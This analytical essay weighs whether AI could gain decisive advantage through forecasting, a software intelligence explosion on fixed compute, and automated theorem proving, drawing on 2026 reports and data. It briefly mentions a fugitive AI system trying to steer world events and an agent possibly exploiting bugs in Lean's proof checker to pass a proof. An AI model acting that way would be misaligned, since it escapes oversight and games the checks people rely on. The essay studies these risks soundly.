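In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster's picture of the present is slightly wrong, by an amount *e*, and that the error doubles every *T* months. After *t* months it has grown to *e* × 2^(*t*/*T*). If the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size *D*, it is useful for

*T* × log₂(*D*/*e*) months.

If errors double every *T* months, somebody who knows the starting state *k* times better can predict *T* × log₂ *k* months further ahead, because their initial error is *k* times smaller. When errors double every month, knowing the starting state ten times better adds 3.3 months. Knowing it a thousand times better adds about ten months, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Each further thousandfold improvement adds only about another ten months.

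Amodei notes that an enormous increase in computing power only slightly extends how far ahead anyone can predict a chaotic system, and that measurement errors may reduce that gain further. Without more accurate observations, a faster computer will mostly produce the same wrong predictions in less time.

Ten months could still matter a great deal in a contest. If human analysts can see three months ahead and their opponent can see thirteen, the opponent may know about a coup or a shortage long before the analysts can prepare for it. The result also depends heavily on the doubling time. A thousandfold improvement would extend the forecast by ten years if errors doubled every year, but by only ten days if they doubled every day. Politics may have no single doubling time. Barak and Edelman claim that companies and states resemble chaotic systems in their sensitivity to starting conditions, not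 that they are chaotic in the strict mathematical sense.

Some things can also be predicted much further ahead than the details can. Nobody can forecast the weather in Stockholm on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. A flaw in a program remains until somebody fixes it, and a country that imports all its fuel will probably still need fuel next year. Money, allies and access to other people's computers are useful in most possible futures, so someone can collect them without knowing which future will come.

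A strategist can also influence events, not just predict them. Suppose an election campaign is one unit off course and the error doubles every month. Without correction, it will be eight units off after three months and about 4,000 after a year. If its managers bring it back to within one unit at the end of every month, it will never be more than two units off. They need to know only what their corrections will do over the next month. With daily corrections by an AI system, the error would grow by only about 2.3 per cent between corrections, so reacting faster can partly substitute for predicting further ahead.

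This works only for someone who can make the corrections. A campaign can change its advertisements, but a fugitive AI system cannot order a foreign army to turn around. Opponents will also push in other directions, and a system sensitive enough for a small push to have a large effect is one where the push's later effects are hard to foresee. Chaos is therefore a good reason to doubt that a secret plan worked out years in advance would succeed, but a much weaker reason to doubt that someone who improvises well would.

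### Whether people are already near the limit

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a stronger claim in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think people already do some important kinds of work almost as well as it can be done. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at two such tasks: forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests.

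Their reason is what they call irreducible error, the part of a forecaster's error that comes from chance in the events themselves. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, makes the idea exact. It is the square of the difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. If an event's true probability is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

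*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

For an event with a 70 per cent chance, the first part of the expected squared error is 0.21 whatever the forecast. If a forecaster says 60 per cent, the second part adds only 0.01. Narayanan and Kapoor are in effect claiming that good forecasters have already made the second part very small.

However, the first part is irreducible only for a forecaster with a fixed set of information. A war that looks like an even chance to a newspaper reader may be nearly certain to a spy who has read the order to attack. The first part is 0.25 at an even chance and less than 0.05 at 95 per cent. People who forecast from public sources might therefore be close to their own limit but far from the limit of an opponent who has broken into the defence ministry's computers.

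Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the question to ask about AI is how much power it will have, not how intelligent it will become. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because of their knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool, so they see no useful sense in which it could be more intelligent than people who are using AI. They grant that machines beat people where speed is decisive, as in chess, but think most work doesn't require such speed. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they think people can automate the fast part and keep control of the whole. They do not expect AI to stop improving, but hope to prevent capable systems from gaining dangerous power.

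In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and his colleagues agree that some error is irreducible but see no reason why the limit should be at the human level. They argue that people differ enormously in skill, and that the best person in a village loses to the best in a city. They suppose that in 1980 Narayanan and Kapoor would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then found "superforecasters" who did better, and later teams and statistical methods did better still. They compare assuming that the latest record is final to learning that the fastest person can run 25 miles per hour and concluding that this is the speed of light.

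This is a good argument that the limit lies above the present record, but it doesn't show how far above, since records can keep being broken by smaller and smaller amounts. Alexander and his colleagues concede that forecasting was a good example for Narayanan and Kapoor to choose, and that there may not be much room left to improve in it. They also argue that the limit on persuasion lies above the present record, since people who had only ever seen their own village could hardly have imagined anyone as persuasive as Ronald Reagan. On intelligence in general, they say it may be pointless to argue over whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but anyone who refused to call him cleverer than a tree shrew would be missing something important.

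In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander later tried to estimate how much forecasting could improve. In 1997, when a computer first beat the world chess champion, a one-pawn handicap was enough to make the computer lose. Computers can now give up the equivalent of 2.4 pawns and still win, so the champions of the 1990s were far from perfect play. From rough comparisons with this and other advances, he estimated that the best possible AI might improve on prediction markets by 4 to 12 percentage points. If a market gave a 50 per cent chance to something that later happened, such an AI would on average have given it 54 to 62 per cent. That would be worth a fortune to a trader who places thousands of bets, but would be much less help to a government deciding once whether to start a war.

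The 2026 essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to comparing AI with people who use AI, because if every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in those people, AI can never overtake them. It notes that Garry Kasparov, the chess champion who lost to a computer in 1997, argued for years that a human and a computer together would beat the best computer alone. The essay argues that the human had become useless by about 2013.

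Its other main example is predicting the shapes of proteins, where methods had levelled off at about 40 per cent accuracy until Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90. People had not been falling short because they were too slow, and their long plateau did not mean they had reached a limit. But a protein usually has a definite shape to find, while the result of an election next year may not be determined by anything that exists today.

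The essay also answers the distinction Narayanan and Kapoor draw between intelligence and power. It grants that the most powerful people are seldom the cleverest, but points out that they hire clever people, such as physicists. On this view, a ruler needs intelligence but can get it from others. If so, a ruler who controlled the best AI would have both intelligence and power, and the distinction would be correct but would not make anyone safer.

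### What would prove each side wrong

Forecasting is a convenient test of this argument because events eventually show who was right. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) that if AI reached the level of the best people and then stopped improving, there might be something special about the human level after all. If it went far beyond them, he wrote, we should expect the same in other skills. He thought the answer would start to become clear within a year and be decisive within two. Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) that, for now, AI and the best human forecasters are too close to separate.

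Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would be wrong if AI systems clearly and repeatedly beat teams of trained forecasters who had the same information and only simple tools. It would gain support if AI systems that differed greatly in other abilities all scored about the same at forecasting, since the remaining error would then probably be chance. The chaos calculation, in which errors keep doubling, implies that each tenfold improvement in accuracy about the present should add about the same number of weeks of foresight. If each improvement instead doubled how far ahead a system could predict, that calculation would be the wrong model.

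A plateau in forecasting would not prove much about the other fields. Daniel Reeves, who has studied prediction markets, thinks AI will become only slightly better than people at forecasting but far better at most other things. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he compares forecasting with Candy Land, a children's board game that takes no skill. A superintelligence couldn't win at Candy Land more often than a child, but nobody would conclude from this that it was harmless.

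Persuasion is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise experiments that ask people whether they believe something, or whether they would give a £20 bonus to charity, because people have little at stake in either answer. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites studies in which AI wins debates as evidence against them, but those studies have the same weakness. A better test would compare how well AI and skilled human persuaders, given equal time, can get people to do something they later regret. Researchers can't ethically make the stakes very high, so fraud cases may be more informative than experiments.

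Testing Barak and Edelman's view would take years. The test would compare firms run by AI with firms whose human chief executives had equally good AI engineers and advisers. If the AI-run firms kept doing better, AI would have a large advantage in long-range strategy, contrary to Barak and Edelman's view. They would be largely right if the AI-run firms did no better over a decade, provided the human chief executives were not simply doing whatever their advisers recommended.

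Narayanan and Kapoor could be wrong about forecasting and still hold their wider view. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that the core of that view is an account of how AI and society affect each other, and that no specific impact is essential to it.

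## Models of AI research on a fixed stock of computers

Most advances in software help with one kind of work, but a better method of training AI could improve AI systems at mathematics, hacking, persuasion and strategy at once. It could also make them better at AI research, so the next improvement comes sooner. In a *software intelligence explosion*, this loop keeps speeding up AI progress while the stock of hardware stays fixed. If only one group had such an explosion for a year, it might get far ahead of everyone else without waiting for new chip factories.

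Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company hands a growing share of its AI development to AI systems and that this speeds up its work. However, it also reports that no system can yet design and build its own successor unaided.

### Chips as apparatus

Researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether a new training method works, and each experiment occupies chips for hours or weeks. If a company had a million AI researchers and no more chips than before, most of them would spend their time waiting to run experiments. They could design experiments that need less compute, but only up to a point, and later ideas would take more experiments to find because the easy ones are found first. On this view, data centres limit the pace of AI research much as colliders limit the pace of particle physics.

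Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) states the objection with a formula that economists use for factories, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

*Y* = (*a* × *K*^*r* + (1 − *a*) × *L*^*r*)^(1/*r*)

Here *K* is compute, *L* is research labour by people or AI systems, and *Y* is the pace of progress in AI software. If *K* and *L* are both set to 1 today, *Y* is also 1 today. The weight *a* lies between 0 and 1 and is roughly the share of today's progress due to compute. The exponent *r* describes how well one input can replace the other. At *r* = 1, a company could make up for any loss of chips by hiring enough researchers. When *r* is negative, neither input can produce progress without the other. At *r* = −1, the formula becomes the bottleneck formula for waiting time, with *a* in place of *s*.

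Now keep compute at 1 and let labour grow without limit. If *r* is negative, *L*^*r* shrinks towards zero, because it is 1 divided by an ever larger number. The labour term disappears, which leaves

highest possible pace = *a*^(1/*r*)

With *a* = 0.5 and *r* = −0.2, this is 2⁵, or 32. With *r* = −0.5, it is only 2², or 4. The next table gives the pace of progress, relative to today's, for *a* = 0.5 and fixed compute.

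| *r* | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

At a maximum speedup of 4 times, ten years of progress would still take two and a half years, while at 32 times it would take less than four months.

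Forethought treats *a* as less important than *r*, but the ceiling is quite sensitive to *a*. At *r* = −0.2, the ceiling drops from 32 to 6 if *a* is 0.7 and rises to about 410 if *a* is 0.3. The ceiling is also proportional to *K*, so once two companies were both near their ceilings, the one with ten times as many chips would progress ten times as fast, however good the other's AI researchers were.

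### How low the ceiling is

The research organisation Epoch AI has used this reasoning to argue against the possibility of a software explosion. In a passage that Forethought quotes, Epoch says it knows of no good estimate of how far AI research needs both inputs, but that inputs are commonly complementary elsewhere in the economy. The elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, which equals 1/(1 − *r*), is about 0.7 in American manufacturing. That makes *r* about −0.4, and Epoch concluded that a software explosion would then fizzle out before efficiency improved tenfold. Forethought calculates that the ceiling would be about 6 for this value, and estimates from the wider economy give ceilings between about 2 and 100.

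Forethought thinks factories are a poor guide to AI research. Economists estimate *r* from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods are also closer to zero, perhaps because firms adapt how they work to use more of whatever is plentiful. This can take a factory decades, but Forethought suggests fast AI researchers might do it in days or weeks.

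The economists' figures also cover only increases in the number of workers, not in their ability. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a company would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but a sixfold gain from human talent alone would already reach the ceiling that the manufacturing figure implies.

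Forethought's strongest argument is that better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that small experiments teach too little, and that the useful ones are close in size to the largest training runs, which grow along with the models. Forethought replies that the largest runs have grown much faster than the world's AI compute over the past ten years, so the world had the compute for fewer experiments of that size, yet algorithms kept improving. But during those years a leading company could still run many such experiments by buying more chips every year, which it could not do in a software explosion.

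Forethought also finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, because researchers with unlimited skilled help could improve every part of the work and end unsuccessful experiments early. This judgement is based partly on conversations with AI researchers, and Forethought admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. Its best guess is that *r* lies between −0.2 and 0. It gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute will rise at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. Effective training compute is the amount that older algorithms would have needed to get the same result.

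Within Forethought's range, the value of *r* matters more as labour grows. A thousandfold increase in labour makes research 10 times faster at one end of the range and 32 times faster at the other, both of which are very fast. A millionfold increase makes it 24 or 1,000 times faster. Limited compute might therefore end an intelligence explosion without preventing one, and even a short explosion could last long enough for the AI's owner to get ahead.

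### Running the formula the other way

The formula treats compute and labour alike, so it also caps the speed-up that a fixed number of researchers could get from more compute. This cap can be absurdly low. If an AI company had today's staff but only an abacus, and its economists assumed *a* = 0.5 and *r* = −0.5, they would calculate that the most powerful computers in the world could make its research at most four times as fast.

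The history of AI raises the same problem. Since 2012, compute for experiments has grown far more than the research workforce. If the ratio of compute to researchers has risen 100,000-fold and the two mattered equally at the start, then with *r* = −0.5 compute's share of the credit for further progress would have fallen to 0.3 per cent. AI companies would have little reason to buy more chips, yet they spend enormous sums on them.

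A defender of the low ceiling can reply that the abacus company example uses the wrong *a*. An extra researcher would be useless to that company, so its *a* should be close to 1. Today's companies spend heavily on both researchers and chips, so a value near 0.5 is more reasonable for them. The defender can also count experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute. These experiments need more compute as the models grow, so the number a company can run has changed much less than its compute has. With this measure, the formula no longer implies that chips should be worthless.

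Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two versions of the formula to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the basic version, labour could easily replace compute, so there would be no ceiling. In the second, which assumes that progress requires experiments at the scale of the largest models, compute may still be a bottleneck. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Four companies over eleven years provide little data on this, and people still did most of the research in that period.

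### Whether each gain pays for the next

Even without a ceiling, an explosion has to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Each improvement in algorithms must add enough research ability to pay for the next, harder one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, analyse this with a model of innovation from 1995 by the economist Charles Jones. Let *A* be the efficiency of algorithms, so that *A* doubles when a given level of ability takes half as much training compute. Then, leaving out a constant:

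growth rate of *A* = *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The parameter λ measures how much extra research labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more or better researchers, so research labour *L* grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, each gain makes the next one come faster. If λ is smaller, progress slows down even if no resource runs out.

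Small differences between λ and β compound over successive doublings. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses estimates that software improvements alone double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long and λ and β are equal, a thousandfold gain (ten doublings) takes 45 months. If λ is instead 0.6 and β is 0.4, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before, and the same gain takes 26 months. If those two values are swapped, it takes 91 months.

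To find out which case applies, researchers usually estimate λ/β by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of the effort that goes into AI research. An explosion requires λ/β to be above 1. Estimates of efficiency growth differ. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three, in which the compute needed for a given result halves every 8, 6 or 7½ months. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 by 2026, which is a halving about every nine months. With the same data on effort, doubling the assumed halving time, for example from 4.5 months to nine, halves the estimate of λ/β.

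The estimates may also be too high for a world with fixed hardware. Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones, and past runs kept getting larger. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the effect with invented figures. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. At the scale of the 2025 run, however, the new algorithms are only 2.5 times as efficient as the old. This correction would lower an estimated λ/β of 1.3 to just under 1. Davidson thinks the real distortion is small because companies probably compare algorithms every few months, so compute grows less between comparisons.

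Much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of the public methods and public data collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Improvements in data made training 12 times as efficient, while improvements in the models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The balance may be different in large models. If it is similar, one source of progress could shrink, because the same collection of text can't be improved forever. However, testing which data help is easy to automate.

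Cunningham and colleagues also tried to measure the whole loop. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more researchers, so gains there have not been enough to sustain further progress on their own. For AI, they measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They calculate that progress would accelerate without more people or chips if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers.

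The loop is therefore still too weak on this estimate, but it has been getting stronger. Two of the economists call the calibration very loose in a 2026 research note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They list several reasons an acceleration might fade, but find none of the evidence for them overwhelming and say they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### What agents do at OpenAI

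Company data can be used to check these models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October coding agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

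Converting these percentages into a speed-up of research requires simplifying assumptions. If research consisted entirely of equal tasks of two to four hours, and the tasks that agents completed took people no time, people would have to do 54 per cent of the work and research could go 1.85 times as fast, compared with 1.3 times in March. In practice somebody has to check the results, and much of research consists of other things, such as deciding what to try. The calculation also leaves out any work agents do that nobody would have had time for.

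Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents. As they learn what agents are good at, the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same, and it may fall while the agents are improving if researchers start handing over harder tasks.

An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), explains that an AI classifier judges whether an agent succeeded and that the published rates leave out sessions with an uncertain outcome. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. Over the previous six months, however, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying in November that people are still central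 to AI development.

Agents also need chips, some of which could have run experiments instead. The simple formula leaves this out because it treats *K* and *L* as separate. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents' work a day.

According to the September report, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of chips had also grown, so it is unclear how much the agents contributed. In the same month, new security rules restricted work on the company's Astra models, and within a week the compute for training them fell by 59 per cent. Researchers moved to other models and used about 85 per cent of the freed compute. This suggests that researchers had useful experiments that they lacked the chips to run, which fits the bottleneck argument, though it does not show how much progress the extra experiments brought. OpenAI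 expects that compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks disappear.

### A faster fall in loss

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published a measure of results instead of activity, the company's *pretraining loss* (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to the fourth. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the words or pieces of words in a test text, so a better model has a lower loss.

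*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis of the figures, covers 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, tested on part of the company's own code. It fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model assigns to the correct next piece of code used to rise by about 2 per cent a year and now rises by about 17 per cent.

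An early software explosion could look like this, but so could several other things. OpenAI's chart doesn't show how much compute each model used, and Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against compute. If OpenAI began training much larger models in 2026, the loss would have fallen faster even without AI systems helping with the research.

gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks something of this kind happened (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, the company fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ideas that people had produced, and used chips it had previously been unable to use well. The timing fits, and gw considers this the leading explanation. If it is right, the rapid fall in loss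 will end when the backlog runs out, whereas in an explosion the loss would fall faster still.

The factor of seven also depends on the slow years before it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years, mostly through later stages of training, which pretraining loss does not measure. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own loss curve in December, describes the same limitation of loss in *Measuring model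 capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI's test text is small and that the company changed how it splits text into pieces, which can affect the scores. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

The loss departed from its trend in 2026, but two broader capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, describes a METR note on why they diverged. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use a longer output, which a test of predicting the next piece of text doesn't measure.

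Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in three of four capability measures, around the time companies introduced reasoning models. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Many people credit coding agents for Anthropic's speed-up, but nobody gave that explanation for OpenAI's, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic may therefore have sped up because it adopted the same kind of training as OpenAI, but later.

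The models describe what happens when research labour grows and compute does not, but during the period these figures cover, OpenAI's chips, agents and training methods all changed together. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Davidson's comparison of old and new algorithms at the same scale would also help. Without such data, outsiders can see that agents do more of the work and that models are improving, but not how much of the improvement the agents caused. The agents' contribution may soon become easier to see, since Lorica reports that Pachocki expects a possible burst of new training algorithms, developed partly by AI, as early as 2027.

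### Whether the gains leave the data centre

An intelligence explosion could make a company's systems extraordinarily good at AI research while they improve much more slowly at negotiation or military planning. Research automated inside a data centre will tend to improve whatever a computer can measure there, such as loss, code speed and benchmark scores. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow abilities from the broad ones that matter in the wider economy. Narrow abilities might be enough to keep the research loop going. But some kinds of research may depend on broad abilities, in which case lacking them would slow the loop.

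One of Epoch AI's four measures gives some support to this worry. It uses WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate when progress on the other three measures did. Epoch suggests that companies have not focused their recent training on such conditions. If that is right, gains in one kind of machine-learning work did not fully carry over to another, and persuasion and strategy are much less similar to either.

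Lorica, however, writes that models have improved at reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity as pretraining loss has fallen. Software can check results in mathematics and much of cybersecurity, so a company can train models for both in the same data centre. An intelligence explosion would therefore probably help someone attacking computer networks sooner than it would help a diplomat.

Automated research might also improve AI indirectly in the other fields. If it produced a system that learned from far fewer examples than today's systems, thousands of copies could talk to people and together gain more experience of persuasion in a year than any human does in a lifetime. The system would improve less at grand strategy, because the results of its decisions would still take years to arrive.

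## Open problems solved by proof

If waiting for instruments is what slows AI down in other fields, AI should pull ahead first in mathematics. In September 2025, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI could help researchers in his field who were stuck, but almost certainly couldn't write a whole paper that was correct and good (quoted in Willison, 2025). Fourteen months later, a mathematician working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

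### Checking without a referee

In Lean, a program called the kernel rejects a proof unless every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, assumptions or earlier results. An AI system can therefore work for a long time without a human referee. It splits a theorem into smaller claims and tries to prove each one. When a step fails, Lean shows where it failed and what still needs to be proved at that point. The system can then change the step or replace the claim. An accepted claim stays proved, so many copies of the system can work on different parts without relying on one another's judgment.

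The kernel cannot help choose a good idea or detect that somebody has stated the wrong theorem. It may also contain bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and similar programs in 2026, after AI models had become good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unless somebody asked it to, but he wrote a new checker and a formal proof that the checker cannot accept a false proof.

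On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper to explain it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A referee who read a page every five minutes, eight hours a day, would need about ten working years.

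Volunteers certified the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in one day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted every step.

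Proofs without such a check are less reliable. When OpenAI released hundreds of results on 6 October, it warned that some of those without a Lean version could have problems (Fortnow, *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). The next day, the company withdrew three manuscripts and repaired 14 because of a sign error, according to *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese article about the race to publish one of the results.

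### Two of the proofs

The Riemann hypothesis is about prime numbers, which are divisible only by themselves and one. There are 25 primes up to 100, and they become rarer among larger numbers. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes lie below any number *x*. For a trillion, the estimate is only 38,263 higher than the true count of about 37.6 billion.

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis concerns the points at which a related function, the zeta function, equals zero. If it is true, then for every *x* above 2,657 the error in the estimate is less than

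√*x* × ln *x* / (8π)

At a trillion, this limit allows an error of about 1.1 million, far more than the actual error. People could already count the primes below a trillion, but showing that the limit holds for every larger number requires a proof.

Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude worked on the proof for months. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore stronger evidence of what an expert and an AI can do together than of what AI can do alone. Torres reports that most of OpenAI's October results, by contrast, came from a single prompt.

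One of those October results was the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It can be illustrated with a map on which every district must get one colour from a long list. Each border has a rule that determines one district's colour from its neighbour's, such as "if this district is red, that one must be green". If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by choosing a colour for one district, following the rules outwards, and starting again with the next colour if that fails.

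This method fails if even 1 per cent of the rules have to be broken, because one bad rule spoils every choice that follows from it. Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard even to distinguish a map where 99 per cent of the rules can hold from one where at most 1 per cent can. This means that a fast method for telling them apart would also give a fast way to solve every other problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

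The conjecture matters because many practical problems are just as hard. One is dividing a network's members into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Since the 1990s computer scientists have had a fast method that always achieves at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum. The new theorem implies that no fast method can guarantee more, unless all those other problems are easy too.

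People had also been getting closer to a proof. Huxiu recounts that Dor Minzer of MIT, who had worked on related problems for seven years, heard on 11 September that OpenAI might have solved this one. Three days later he and two doctoral students posted a 95-page proof of a weaker result. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, found a completely new kind of code in OpenAI's proof and called it "alien craziness". Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

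### The other results, and what stayed open

The October release also contained a proof that L = BPL, which means that a program with barely enough memory to keep its place in the data can't solve any more problems by making random choices than it can without them. Aaronson notes that nobody seriously doubted this, though a community of researchers had been trying to prove it.

On 26 October OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Its models had found the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version existed the next day. The same release contained a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted this proof in November, according to Kagan-Kans. The proof relied on earlier human work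 that the committee thought OpenAI had not properly credited.

OpenAI also disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis that day. Many claims about which problems computers cannot solve quickly depend on this hypothesis, so computer scientists will have to revisit some of them. But the disproof does not offer a practical shortcut for every difficult problem (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*).

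Smaller companies could do this kind of work too. In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be at certain yes-or-no questions. The Quantum Insider reports that its system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run.

Some famous problems were still open in late November. Yam News, a Taiwanese outlet, listed P versus NP and the "mass gap" half of the Yang–Mills problem, which is to show that the theory's particles cannot be arbitrarily light. Progress was also slower on elliptic curves, a type of equation whose rank measures how plentiful its fractional solutions are. Nobody knows whether ranks have a limit. Quanta Magazine reported in November that AI-assisted searches had raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 since August. A computer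 can check a record-breaking curve, yet the searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, so a good automatic check does not by itself produce a new idea.

P versus NP is the open problem with the clearest connection to power. It is the question of whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly can also be solved quickly. Since it is easy to check whether a guessed key opens a message, a fast and practical method for solving such problems would break nearly all encryption. Most computer scientists expect that no such method exists. A proof of that would not help an attacker, but it would not guarantee that encryption is safe either, because a problem can be hard in the worst case and easy for the keys people actually use.

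### What a theorem gives its owner

Many of the 2026 results would do little to help someone seeking power. The Unique Games theorem, for example, sets a limit on everyone, including the owner of the best AI. The limit applies only to guarantees that cover every possible case, so a planner might still find an excellent solution for one particular power grid or supply network. But the theorem does not help anyone find that solution.

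Other theorems show that something exists without giving a practical way to get it. Aaronson describes a proof that a quantum computer could carry out any operation quickly if it could consult the right table of answers. The proof doesn't give an efficient way to make the table.

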